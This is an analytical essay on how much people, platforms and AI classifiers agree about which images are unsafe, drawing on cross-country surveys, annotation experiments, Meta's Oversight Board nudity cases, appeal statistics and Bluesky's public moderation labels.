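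Countries clearly differ, but most are also divided internally. If we weight the 24 countries equally, two people from the same country would disagree about pornography 44% of the time, and two people from different countries 50% of the time. Some pairs of countries differ much more than this average. Two Japanese adults would disagree 32% of the time and two Indonesian adults about 26%, but a Japanese adult and an Indonesian adult would disagree 71% of the time.

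Nationality matters more for attitudes to homosexuality, which 5% of Germans and 96% of Nigerians call morally unacceptable. On that question, two people from the same country would disagree 31% of the time, and two from different countries 46%. Pictures of same-sex couples may therefore divide countries more than pornography in general does.

Pew also found that women in South Korea and Spain are 22 percentage points more likely than men to disapprove of viewing pornography. Younger people, people with more education and people for whom religion is less important tend to disapprove less. A panel of young male engineers could therefore be unusually tolerant of sexual images, whichever country they came from. However, Pew asked whether watching pornography is moral, and people who disagree about that may still agree on which pictures are pornographic.

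In *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) showed 816 photographs from a standard psychological collection to 120 students at Zhejiang University in China, who rated how happy or unhappy each one made them feel. Huang and colleagues compared these ratings with those given by 100 students in Florida in 2001. The table shows how many pictures each group rated as unpleasant on average.

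| Type of picture | American women | Chinese women | American men | Chinese men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic (100) | 31 | 67 | 17 | 15 |
| Mutilation (46) | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| Violence (52) | 50 | 48 | 48 | 45 |

Chinese and American women and men all disliked nearly all the pictures of mutilation and violence. Chinese and American women differed sharply over the erotic pictures, while the men hardly differed. Of these pictures, Chinese women gave their highest ratings to weddings and romantic scenes without nudity, whereas American women commonly gave theirs to nudes. Chinese women and Chinese men differed on 52 pictures, more than women in the two countries did, so a single "Chinese view" of these pictures would not describe either sex well.

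The students rated how the images made them feel, not how safe the images were. The Chinese ratings also date from 2012, 11 years after the American ones, and the Chinese study excluded smokers, drinkers and people with a psychiatric history. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the different entry rules may have exaggerated the cultural difference.

Other comparisons found more similarity. According to *A Systematic Review of International Affective Picture System (IAPS) around the World*, which covers research on the same collection, Chinese and American ratings correlate strongly. *Nencki Affective Picture System* found no differences in how 40 Iranians and 39 Europeans rated 170 photographs from a different collection, though groups that small would reveal only fairly large differences.

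### Harms that outsiders miss

Two people can disagree about a picture because they have different standards, or because only one of them knows what it means. A photograph of a man in a green hat beside his wife and her colleague is unremarkable in most countries, but in China a green hat means that a man's wife is unfaithful. Explaining the symbol could settle this kind of disagreement, but an explanation would not change the mind of someone who understands a nude and objects to it.

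Memes often depend on local knowledge. *Multi3Hate* (2024) had people in several countries judge whether the same 300 memes were hate speech, with the captions translated into their own languages. On average, the countries' majority labels agreed significantly less than those of randomly formed groups of annotators. Country therefore affected the labels beyond chance differences between groups, although the translations may account for some of this effect.

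Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, tried to measure how much local knowledge changes a safety rating. They wrote 10,709 prompts for scenes that look harmless to outsiders but have a documented offensive meaning in one of six regions. Another 2,648 prompts served as controls and described harms anyone would recognise, such as a robbery at gunpoint. The regional raters were six personas of one language model, each a "cultural anthropologist" with a summary of a region's history, taboos and coded references. Jang and colleagues compared their scores with those of the same model without a persona.

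The model gave the culture-specific prompts an average score of 7.74 on a scale from 0 to 10 when it had the persona for the relevant region, and 6.92 when it had no persona. Its scores for the control prompts were almost identical with and without the persona. The table shows how much the regional persona added to the score for each type of harm that had both kinds of prompt.

| Type of harm | Culture-specific prompts | Controls |
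|---|---|---|
| Hate | +0.99 | −0.24 |
| Violence | +0.98 | −0.11 |
| Sexual | +0.90 | +0.70 |
| Mockery | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Privacy | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Disturbing, such as gore | +0.13 | −0.29 |
| Self-harm | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| Fraud | −0.35 | −0.13 |

Political and religious prompts also showed large gaps, but they had no controls. The high figure for violence probably comes from symbols rather than bloodshed, since one of the "violent" scenes is a market charm of a folk saint next to banknotes. The personas were also stricter about the controls for sexual content, so they seem to have applied a stricter standard to sex in general, with local knowledge adding only about 0.2 points.

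Jang and colleagues tested whether the cultural summary given to a persona mattered or only the persona's title. When they gave the East Asian persona the summary for Europe, its average score for East Asian prompts fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the model's average of 7.45 with no summary. But in a pilot with 120 prompts, the gap disappeared when they told every judge to consider coded meanings and told the personas not to inflate their scores. Apparently the model could already recognize many of the codes when instructed to look for them.

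People took part only in checking the prompts. Twenty-six volunteers from the six regions reviewed them, and Jang and colleagues kept a prompt if at least one native speaker confirmed it as harmful. South America had only two volunteers, one from Brazil and one from Argentina. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that such harms exist, but it provides little evidence of how many people in a region would object to them or how often human raters from elsewhere would miss them.

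### Rules from two disability communities

In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had people label generated images under rules written for particular communities. They worked with disability experts to write one set of rules for images of people who are blind or have low vision and another for images of people with dwarfism, and two advocacy organisations helped refine them. Each set lists six representational harms, or ways a picture can misportray the group, and none of the rules concerns nudity or gore. A picture breaks the rules if, for example, it shows a blind person wearing a blindfold at work or an adult with dwarfism dressed as a child.

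Community members wrote 400 prompts about everyday activities for each group, and three image models turned them into 2,400 pictures. Two standard safety detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma2, rated every picture safe. The experts found that 32.2% of the pictures for the blind and low-vision group broke that group's guidelines, and 37.5% of the pictures for the dwarfism group broke theirs.

The detectors screened for other things, such as sex, violence and hate, so this result reflects a difference in what "unsafe" covers more than a malfunction. One of the dwarfism rules also requires the picture to include a person with dwarfism if the prompt asked for one. An ordinary photograph of an office worker can therefore break that rule, and nobody could tell from the photograph alone.

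Three experts labeled the same 100 images for each community to test agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for blindness and low vision and 0.97 for dwarfism. People who share a rulebook can therefore apply a label very consistently even when a system without that rulebook has no such label. But the experts were researchers who had worked closely with the communities, and Xu and colleagues chose them partly to spare community members from seeing offensive pictures. We can't infer from their agreement whether blind people, or people with dwarfism, agree among themselves.

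The experts also agreed less on the individual rules than on the overall verdict. For dwarfism, kappa was 0.91 on whether the picture left out people with dwarfism, but only 0.22 on whether it infantilised them, which the experts rarely reported. Both scores are below the 0.97 for the overall verdict, so the experts must sometimes have agreed that a picture was unsafe but chosen different reasons.

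Xu and colleagues then tried to teach the guidelines to AI models. The table gives the best F1 score for each method. F1 combines the share of flagged images that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking images that the system flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Blindness and low vision | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Written guidelines only | 0.35 | 0.57 |
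| Guidelines plus a few labeled examples | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Yes-or-no questions based on the guidelines | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on 90 or 40 examples | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training image | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Fewer than 100 examples per community clearly improved the results, but they remained well below the score of about 0.9 that detectors reach on conventional harms. For dwarfism, copying the label of the most similar training image worked better than fine-tuning. With 600 examples, fine-tuning passed 0.8 for dwarfism but hardly improved for blindness and low vision, where the experts had also agreed less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

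The fine-tuned models adapted only partly to rule changes. When Xu and colleagues deleted one harm from the guidelines after training, the models still flagged some images for it, and their scores for the other harms changed by 16% to 23% on average. Adding a harm changed the other scores by 18% to 29%. A community that revises its guidelines may therefore need to retrain the detector.

### Which categories vary most?

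Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, covered the widest range of harms. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of post, which they described in words. People said how much they would fine whoever posted each one and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. The researchers ranked the harms in each country by the average amounts.

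Correlations between countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest harms and least about those in between. Every country ranked at least one harm to vulnerable groups, such as children, among its six worst and ranked clickbait last or second to last.

Sexual content produced some of the largest disagreements. Sexually explicit language and depictions of adult sexual activity each ranked 43 places higher in one country than in another. Egyptians ranked sexual content as more serious than people elsewhere did, with a median position of 21.5, compared with 32 in the United States and 43.5 in Vietnam. The gap for pictures of mutilated people was 39 places, although both Chinese and American students found such pictures unpleasant. People may share a reaction to gore but disagree about how urgently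 a company should remove it.

The largest gaps, 45 places each, were for the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury. People in Vietnam and Indonesia ranked sexualised minors and child nudity as less severe than people elsewhere did. The international consensus about child abuse imagery may therefore weaken for milder pictures, unless people imagined different things when they read the descriptions.

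The correlations seem too high to support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that there was far more disagreement than agreement between countries. Each place up a ranking raised the average severity by only 1.5% to 3%, and each average came from about 100 people, so chance alone could move a harm several places. Gaps of more than 40 places are probably real. The survey reports country averages, so it doesn't show how much people disagreed within each country.

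These studies suggest that judgements differ least between countries on the sexual exploitation of children and on whether gore is unpleasant. They differ most on adult sexual content and on hate, religion and politics, where the meaning of a picture often depends on local history. Studies that directly compared variation within and between groups found more variation within groups. The main exceptions are symbols that only insiders understand and a few moral questions, such as homosexuality, on which whole countries lean heavily one way.

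### Do group averages stereotype people?

Davani and colleagues warn that attempts to diversify a pool of raters can reduce people to their demographics. They also write that a group's tendency to find more content offensive does not mean platforms should moderate that group's content differently, and that no group's labels are more "correct" than another's.

The figures support the first warning. Someone guessing whether an adult in Pew's survey disapproves of pornography would be right about 51% of the time without knowing the person's country. If they knew the country and always guessed its majority view, they would still be right only 64% of the time.

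Values may predict judgements better than nationality does. Davani and colleagues gave raters a questionnaire about moral concerns, including care for people who suffer. Raters who scored one point higher on care than their country's average gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher, whereas the country's average score had no significant effect. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, a survey of 13,475 people in ten countries, also found personal values informative. But 0.14 points is a small effect, and sorting raters into six groups with similar moral views did not reliably make them agree. Reliability within those groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18.

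The objection applies more strongly to model personas than to surveys, because a persona represents a whole region as one character. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the folk saints they linked to crime have many law-abiding followers, and that relying on news and legal sources may have reproduced the police's view of a minority religion. They have marked the affected prompts for review.

Ignoring groups would still make somebody's views the default, and a small community would nearly always be outvoted. A randomly chosen panel of five would rarely include anyone with dwarfism, and the other members might see nothing wrong with a picture of an adult dressed as a toddler. It therefore makes sense to use group membership to decide whom to ask, but not to predict what they will say.

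## How far do written rules make labels consistent?

Three experts using a rulebook agreed almost perfectly about pictures of people with dwarfism, whereas DIVE's raters, who gave their own reactions, agreed only weakly about disputed pictures. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of labelling prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotators apply a written rule whether or not they like it, while descriptive annotators say what they think, so their labels work like survey answers.

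Two raters who give their honest opinions can disagree without either being wrong. If they disagree while applying the same rule, one of them has misread it or the rule doesn't cover the case, so the team can retrain the rater or rewrite the rule. Röttger and colleagues think that asking for opinions and applying a rule can each be right, depending on what the labels are for. They object to datasets that mix the two, because the labels then neither record the range of opinion nor apply one standard. Yang and colleagues' one-word tag, "unsafe", seems to have mixed them, since they describe no rule and weren't surveying opinion.

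### Short definitions and full guidelines

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 200 Twitter posts. They randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20, and each person labelled every post as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
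| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

These scores imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of all labels in the first two groups and a sixth in the third group. These base rates are too similar to explain the jump in kappa.

The short definition didn't make labels any more consistent. People who had it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal views, so they probably relied on their own views too. This suggests that one-sentence legal tests, such as the English definition of obscenity, may not produce consistent judgments either, although jurors discuss a case before they decide.

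The experiment is five years old and used short texts and a single set of guidelines, so its 0.78 can't be used to predict the result for images. Rules also help less with hard cases. DIVE's policy raters had a written policy but still agreed only weakly about the disputed pictures. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, which raters have to fill with their own judgement.

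### Spotting a feature or finding a violation

One way to write a rule is to list the visible features that make a picture unsafe, such as a bare nipple. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that applying such a list mechanically produces different labels from asking people whether a picture breaks the rule.

The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high skin exposure in clothes or high sugar content in meals. For each code they collected 2,000 items, which were photographs for the first three codes and text for the fourth. Twenty people marked which features each item had, without knowing about any code, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone marked at least one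 feature. Another twenty people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

Logically, both methods should give the same answer, but the people who only looked for features found more violations in all four settings. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meal photographs but only 3.5% of the comments. With the 5% significance threshold used, chance alone could produce that 3.5%.

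The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told the first group what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suit an office or school. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could hurt someone. Saying that a skirt breaks the dress code might hurt the wearer, whereas wrongly calling it short does little harm. Whatever the cause, the whole group leans the same way, so hiring more raters would not remove the gap.

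Models trained on feature labels inherited the labels' tendency to find too many violations, judged against people's direct verdicts. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. This comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the goal is to reproduce human judgement. A company that wants strict enforcement might prefer the feature labels.

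If people treat generated images the same way, a team that asks raters "Does this show nudity?" will train a stricter model than a team that asks "Does this break our nudity rule?" The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, because rejecting a generated picture doesn't punish anyone for posting it. Balagopalan and colleagues also avoided the hardest features. They left "sexually provocative" out of their dress code because they wanted features that raters could judge without guessing anyone's intentions.

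### Changing the rule changes the label

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, called SafeEditBench. Each pair has an unsafe picture and a copy in which an image editor has replaced the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators found none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest. Half of the images were edited copies, so the annotators must have labelled some of those unsafe too. The strictest policy prohibits any kiss or physical intimacy, which makes a picture of a couple embracing unsafe.

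The range is this wide partly by design. Google's AI model Gemini wrote the policies, and Piao and colleagues describe the two extremes as counterintuitive. The benchmark therefore shows how much a rule can change a label, but not how much real companies' rules differ.

Piao and colleagues also trained models on one policy and tested them on the others. A model trained on the most permissive policy labeled everything safe, which was correct under that policy but useless under the others. They also report severe drops for a model trained on the strictest policy, but most of its weakness was there before training. Its accuracy under the most permissive policy was 41%, compared with 47% before training, and its F1 score under the next most permissive policy was 0.19, compared with 0.21.

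A more realistic case is *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025), which tests Google's image classifier on an existing dataset called UnsafeBench. The researchers kept 603 test images from the categories closest to Google's policies and relabelled them under those policies. They report a significant drop in the number of unsafe images but don't say how many labels changed. The drop must have been large for violence and dangerous content, because for those two categories they dropped F1 and mainly reported how often classifiers flagged harmless images. Two rival models caught 80% of the remaining dangerous images, so there could have been as few as five.

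The wording of Google's policies helps explain the drop. An image counts as dangerous only if it facilitates or encourages something that could cause real-world harm, so a picture that merely shows self-harm may pass. The sexual policy covers explicit or graphic sexual acts and gives pornography and erotic nudity as examples, so a suggestive pose may pass too.

Sometimes relabelling just corrects mistakes. *VModA* reports finding inconsistent or controversial labels in several public image datasets and sending corrections to the maintainers, two of whom confirmed the updates. Labels corrected this way should stop changing once someone has checked them, whereas those that changed because the rule changed may change again with the next rule.

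### Can AI models apply the rules?

If a rule is clear enough, software should be able to apply it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* with 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. In one set of tests, they gave AI models the platform's policy in varying detail. In another, they gave the models past decisions as examples, usually ten for each type of violation.

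With only short definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, but using examples cost 2.7 times as much. Only about 27 of those posts were unsafe, so small differences between scores mean little. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers reconstructed part of the policy from other documents, including those of the company whose software scans Bluesky's images.

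Two of the researchers supplied the reference labels, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They had practised on 100 posts and written a codebook, and their kappa across all 4,000 posts was 0.81. This score is inflated because it pools very different posts, including 1,000 from news organisations and similar accounts on which the two never disagreed. They disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than were finally labelled unsafe. That implies a kappa of at most 0.62 for the random posts, and about 0.41 if half of the disputed posts were finally labelled unsafe. Most of the disputes across the benchmark concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts, so they probably agreed more about sexual images.

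Two of the researchers also independently judged which decision was better on posts where two AI models had disagreed. Their kappa was only 0.27. They had four answers to choose from and saw only disputed posts, so this score isn't comparable with 0.81. But it suggests that people who share a codebook can still prefer different readings of the same rule.

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand how rules and exceptions fit together. Lu and colleagues extracted 93 rules from the policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, and matched them to 2,166 combinations of image and text. In 1,248 of these cases, including 360 of the 666 about nudity or sexualised content, the correct answer was that nobody could decide yet, because information about the audience or purpose was missing. They included such cases deliberately, so the proportion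 doesn't show how common they are on real platforms.

The best of ten models scored 64.5 out of 100 at identifying which cases could be decided, while two trained experts averaged 88.9. Giving the models the relevant rules changed their scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. When Lu and colleagues supplied the missing context in several versions, the best model got every version right in only 35% of cases, compared with 84% for the experts. Newer models may do better. The experts' scores suggest that trained human panels can apply rules with exceptions fairly consistently if they know who will see an image and why.

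### One photograph under several rules

Suppose a rater sees a photograph of a mother breastfeeding her baby, with her other nipple visible. In 2008, Facebook's rules counted a breast as fully exposed if the nipple or areola was showing, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*. Under Google's policy for ShieldGemma 2, the label depends on whether the content is sexual. Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, the current policy for Facebook and Instagram, still bans visible female nipples but makes exceptions for breastfeeding, protest and medical images. The table shows how these rules would probably apply to four similar photographs.

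| Photograph | Bare-nipple rule (Facebook, 2008) | Sexual-content rule (Google) | Rule with exceptions (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby feeding, no nipple visible | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Baby feeding, other nipple visible | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Baby asleep after feeding, nipple visible | Unsafe | Safe | Depends on what counts as a breastfeeding context |
| Woman checking her bare breast for lumps | Unsafe | Safe | Safe, with a warning label |

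Bluesky distinguishes "sexual" images, which imply sexual intent, from "nudity", which covers non-sexual pictures of a naked or partly naked body. The second photograph would probably count as nudity. Majumdar and colleagues treated both labels as unsafe, so the photograph could be unsafe in their benchmark and safe in Google's, even though it isn't sexual under either definition.

The bare-nipple rule should produce the most agreement because raters only have to check whether a nipple is visible. Under a rule about sexual content, they have to judge what the picture is for, which is harder when someone has posed a breastfeeding scene to arouse. Meta's exceptions also depend on context, and each one needs its own boundary.

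Techdirt, drawing partly on the radio programme Radiolab, describes how Facebook revised its rule on breastfeeding photos as new cases appeared. Moderators removed pictures of babies who had fallen asleep after feeding, because the baby's head no longer hid the nipple. When people posted pornography that imitated breastfeeding, Facebook required the person being fed to be an infant, and moderators then had to judge whether the child looked old enough to walk. Around 2011, a moderator found a photograph of a teenage girl breastfeeding a baby goat, apparently a traditional way of keeping herds alive through droughts in Kenya. The team removed the photograph and amended the rule to say that animals do not count as babies.

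The correct label for the mother's photograph changed over time. In 2012 Facebook still banned an exposed breast that was not being used for feeding, but in 2014 it began to allow a nursing mother's other breast. Meta also relaxed its rules for medical images, and *Meta allows more nudity in a medical context* (Saliou, 2022) reports that it did so again in June 2022. The correct label still depends on how the photograph is used. Under Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard for advertisers, ads must show breastfeeding images with visible nipples only to adults.

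Meta's policy also covers AI-generated images. But a newly generated image has no caption or audience yet, so a rater labeling it for training has to guess whether an exception applies.

### A rule can be consistent and still be wrong

A label is reliable if raters keep applying it to the same items, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Facebook's early nipple rule probably produced the most reliable labels of any rule in the table, but breastfeeding mothers protested against it. The Irish Times' *freethenipple facebook and instagram told to overhaul ban on bare breasts* (2023) reports that they had held a "nurse-in" at Facebook's headquarters more than a decade earlier. Better agreement among moderators would not have satisfied them, because they objected to the rule itself. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, likewise criticised the current rule in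 its *Multiple Case Decision* for assuming that every body is either male or female.

In the earlier formula, a written rule reduces individual slips (e) and replaces each rater's own standard with the rule's. Any gap between the rule and the public's standard then becomes part of the shared lean (b), which kappa doesn't measure.

The protests don't show what the public's standard is, either. Meta says it restricts nudity because some users may be sensitive to it, particularly due to their age or cultural background. The rule affects those users too, and some of them might prefer the 2008 version.

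A company can reply that people will never all agree, so it needs a rule its staff can enforce. Facebook acknowledged in 2015 that people from different backgrounds have different ideas about what is appropriate to share (McCarthy, 2015). Techdirt points out that Facebook had more than 10,000 people making these decisions, and that what is obvious to one may not be obvious to another. Röttger and colleagues make a similar case for prescriptive labels, arguing that a company that moderates by a policy needs training data that follows it, and that a written rule lets outsiders see and challenge the standard.

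This is a good reply, and the breastfeeding case supports it. The mothers could campaign against the nipple rule because Facebook had told them what it was, which they couldn't have done if raters had been applying an unstated standard. The company eventually changed the rule.

But the reply supports only the modest claim that a model follows a particular rule, and the company still has to defend its choice of rule. It also doesn't help Yang and colleagues, who justified using two people with a claim about consensus rather than about a rule.

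## How consistent are platforms' moderation decisions and image filters?

Social media companies have more practice than anyone else at applying written rules to images. They employ trained reviewers, run classifiers on uploads and hear appeals, so their labels should be about as consistent as such labels can get. When two decisions about the same picture conflict, someone may have misapplied the rule, which better training would fix. But the decisions may also have followed different rules, or the rule may have left out context that mattered, and better training would not fix either of those problems.

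### Nudity cases at the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, reviewed the removal of an Instagram post in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. A user in Brazil had posted the picture in October 2020, during a breast cancer awareness campaign. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed a nipple. A nudity classifier removed the post, although Facebook's rules explicitly allowed nipples for breast cancer awareness. The classifier had failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. The user appealed, but the company restored the post only in December, after the Board had taken the case.

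Facebook (now Meta) admitted the mistake and asked the Board to drop the case, but the Board refused. It also found that Instagram's own guidelines allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness, and that the company had not told users that Facebook's longer rules took precedence. A reviewer using Instagram's guidelines and one using Facebook's could therefore have labelled the picture differently without either making a mistake.

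In July 2021, Meta improved Instagram's detection of text about breast cancer, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. In one 30-day period in 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. But Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) describes 15 more posts that the company had removed under the same nudity policy, including drawings of symptoms and photographs of nipple tattoos.

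The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes a case in which human reviewers contradicted one another. An American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two pictures to Instagram to raise money for one partner's surgery to create a flatter chest. Both showed bare chests with the nipples covered. Moderators cleared the first post after three users reported it, but another moderator removed it after a fourth report. Moderators cleared the second post twice and removed it on the third review. The couple appealed, and other reviewers upheld both removals. Meta called the removals errors only after the Board selected the posts for review.

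Repeated review makes this kind of outcome likely, because a post stays up only until one reviewer objects. If each reviewer independently has a probability q of removing a picture, the probability that it survives k reviews is

survival = (1 − q)ᵏ

A picture that four out of five reviewers would clear has a 41% chance of passing all four of its reviews if it is reviewed four times. The final decision on a picture that is reported many times therefore tends to reflect the strictest reviewer who saw it rather than a typical one.

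The reviewers may also have been following their instructions. Meta's internal guidance treated a covered bare breast as a sexually suggestive pose and a link to a fundraising page as an implicit offer. A post with both counted as sexual solicitation, although the public version of the rule required the offer to be for something sexual. Meta's separate nudity policy allowed covered nipples, so it permitted the same picture that the solicitation guidance treated as sexually suggestive.

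Meta's nudity policy required reviewers to judge a person's sex from a picture, then look for signs of gender identity, and in some cases assess surgical scars. Meta had at least 18 more internal notes about nipples and the exceptions for them. It told the Oversight Board that it would have allowed even uncovered nipples in these two posts because of their non-binary context, whereas an identical picture from a woman who is not transgender could break the rule. The Board called the standard unworkable and asked for criteria that do not depend on sex or gender. Meta restored the posts but has kept its ban on visible female nipples.

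Meta also said that it does not ultimately base its nudity policy on public morals, because moral standards around nudity "differ so widely across cultures". It had an incentive to say this, since human rights bodies distrust restrictions that rest on one tradition's morals. Still, Meta has a lot of experience with nudity complaints, and it assumes wide disagreement, whereas the D3PO researchers assumed that people vary little.

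### How often do platforms reverse their decisions?

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct in mid-2026. These figures cover all of its policies, not just nudity. Meta also counts the nudity posts it restores, but according to the report, it restores some because circumstances have changed, so that count is not an exact measure of error.

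Outside reviewers find many more mistakes. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, users can take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. According to its *Transparency Report* (2025), Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than half of the platforms' decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity where it had received and reviewed the content. Its overall figure for the same period, more than three-quarters, is less informative because it includes cases that users won when the platform did not send the content (TechBuzz Ireland, *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*).

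The centre's caseload has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received 24,000 disputes and decided more than 10,000, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The centre could review the content in only about 3,000 of those decisions. Nudity was again one of the main subjects. Euronews (2026) reported one case in which Facebook had wrongly removed a Czech photographer's pictures under its nudity rules.

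Meta's error rate of about 9% and the centre's reversal rate of more than 50% could both be right, because people choose whether to appeal. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the chance that someone appeals against a wrong removal, and c the chance that someone appeals against a correct one. Then

share of appeals that succeed = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × c)

Suppose that 10% of removals are wrong, and that people appeal 20% of wrong removals but only 2% of correct ones. Then 53% of appeals should succeed, even though 90% of removals are correct. The real appeal rates are unknown. The two sources also differ in that Meta judges its own errors across every policy, while the centre's nudity figure covers several platforms and reflects the centre's reading of their rules.

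The Oversight Board's cases are an even less random sample, because the Board picks a few that raise wider issues. Appeals also reveal little about nudity that a platform wrongly leaves up, since the person who posted it has no reason to appeal.

Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge* reports the largest reversal figure, nearly 50 million decisions in two years across all subjects. Calculating a reversal rate for nudity would require the total number of decisions and a breakdown by subject. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms must give a reason for each decision, but the most common reason is "Other violation of provider's terms and services", according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026).

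Auditing a random sample of decisions would avoid the bias of looking only at those that users appeal, and in the breast cancer case the Board recommended such audits for automated removals. But people would still have to label the sample, and their labels can change with training and workflow. Meta estimates how common nudity is on its platforms by having reviewers label samples of content. On Instagram the estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% of content to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected the labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a similar explanation for an earlier rise on both Facebook and Instagram.

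On Facebook, the nudity estimate fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, which Meta credits to its use of large language models in enforcement. Retraining the people who measure nudity changed the Instagram estimate about as much as this new way of removing nudity changed Facebook's.

### Bluesky's public labels

Bluesky publishes every label it applies, so outsiders can check its decisions without waiting for an appeal. Singh and colleagues collected the labels from 2025 and retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million of them. They then sampled about 111 posts per label and judged whether each was safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies.

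| Label | Bluesky's description | Default treatment | Posts | Median delay | Researchers agreed it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Explicit sexual images | Hidden | 7.4 million | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | "Does not include nudity" | Warning | 2.2 million | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Nudity | For example, artistic nudes | Shown | 271,000 | 8.1 seconds | 94% |
| Sexual-figurative | Art with explicit or suggestive themes | Shown | 135,000 | 10.8 days | 95% |

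Software usually applies the first three labels. A classifier from the company Hive scores each image on 128 visual classes, such as visible underwear or sexual activity. Bluesky's rules compare 16 of these scores with fixed thresholds, checking for porn first, then sexual content, then nudity. For example, a score of 0.90 for sexual activity is enough for the porn label. These details come from code that Bluesky published in 2024 and may have changed since. The fourth label takes days to appear because staff apply it mostly when artists appeal against an automatic label on their drawings.

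The perfect score for porn came from a fairly easy test, because Singh and colleagues counted a label as correct if they thought the post was unsafe in any way. An artistic nude labeled as porn could count as correct, although Bluesky hides porn and shows nudity by default.

Bluesky also fails to label many unsafe posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled only six of those. With so few unsafe posts, the true share that Bluesky labels could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. Most of the missed posts were in categories such as rudeness, where staff usually see a post only if somebody reports it. In the categories that software handles, Bluesky caught six out of ten unsafe posts.

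Bluesky withdrew 206,724 labels from posts, mostly of types that software applies, such as porn, sexual and nudity. For the sexual label, the median withdrawal came 3.4 days after the post went up, and by then many of the people who would have seen the post had probably moved on. The withdrawals equal about 1.3% of the 15.7 million labels Bluesky put on posts in 2025, although some may be of older labels. The researchers thought that 14% of the posts with the sexual label were safe. If they were even roughly right, most wrong labels of that kind probably stay in place, so a low reversal rate is poor evidence of accuracy.

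Bluesky uses the same labels for sexual content in every country and lets users with different tastes change how the app treats each one. It runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with demands from national authorities, and users there cannot adjust those. The five services had issued only 115 labels between them: 68 for Germany, 31 for Turkey and 16 for Brazil. Nearly all of these labels hide a post or an account without naming a category, so nobody can tell from the label whether nudity was involved. Some came days or weeks after the post, and a few of the German ones took almost a year.

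### Older filters and pictures of women

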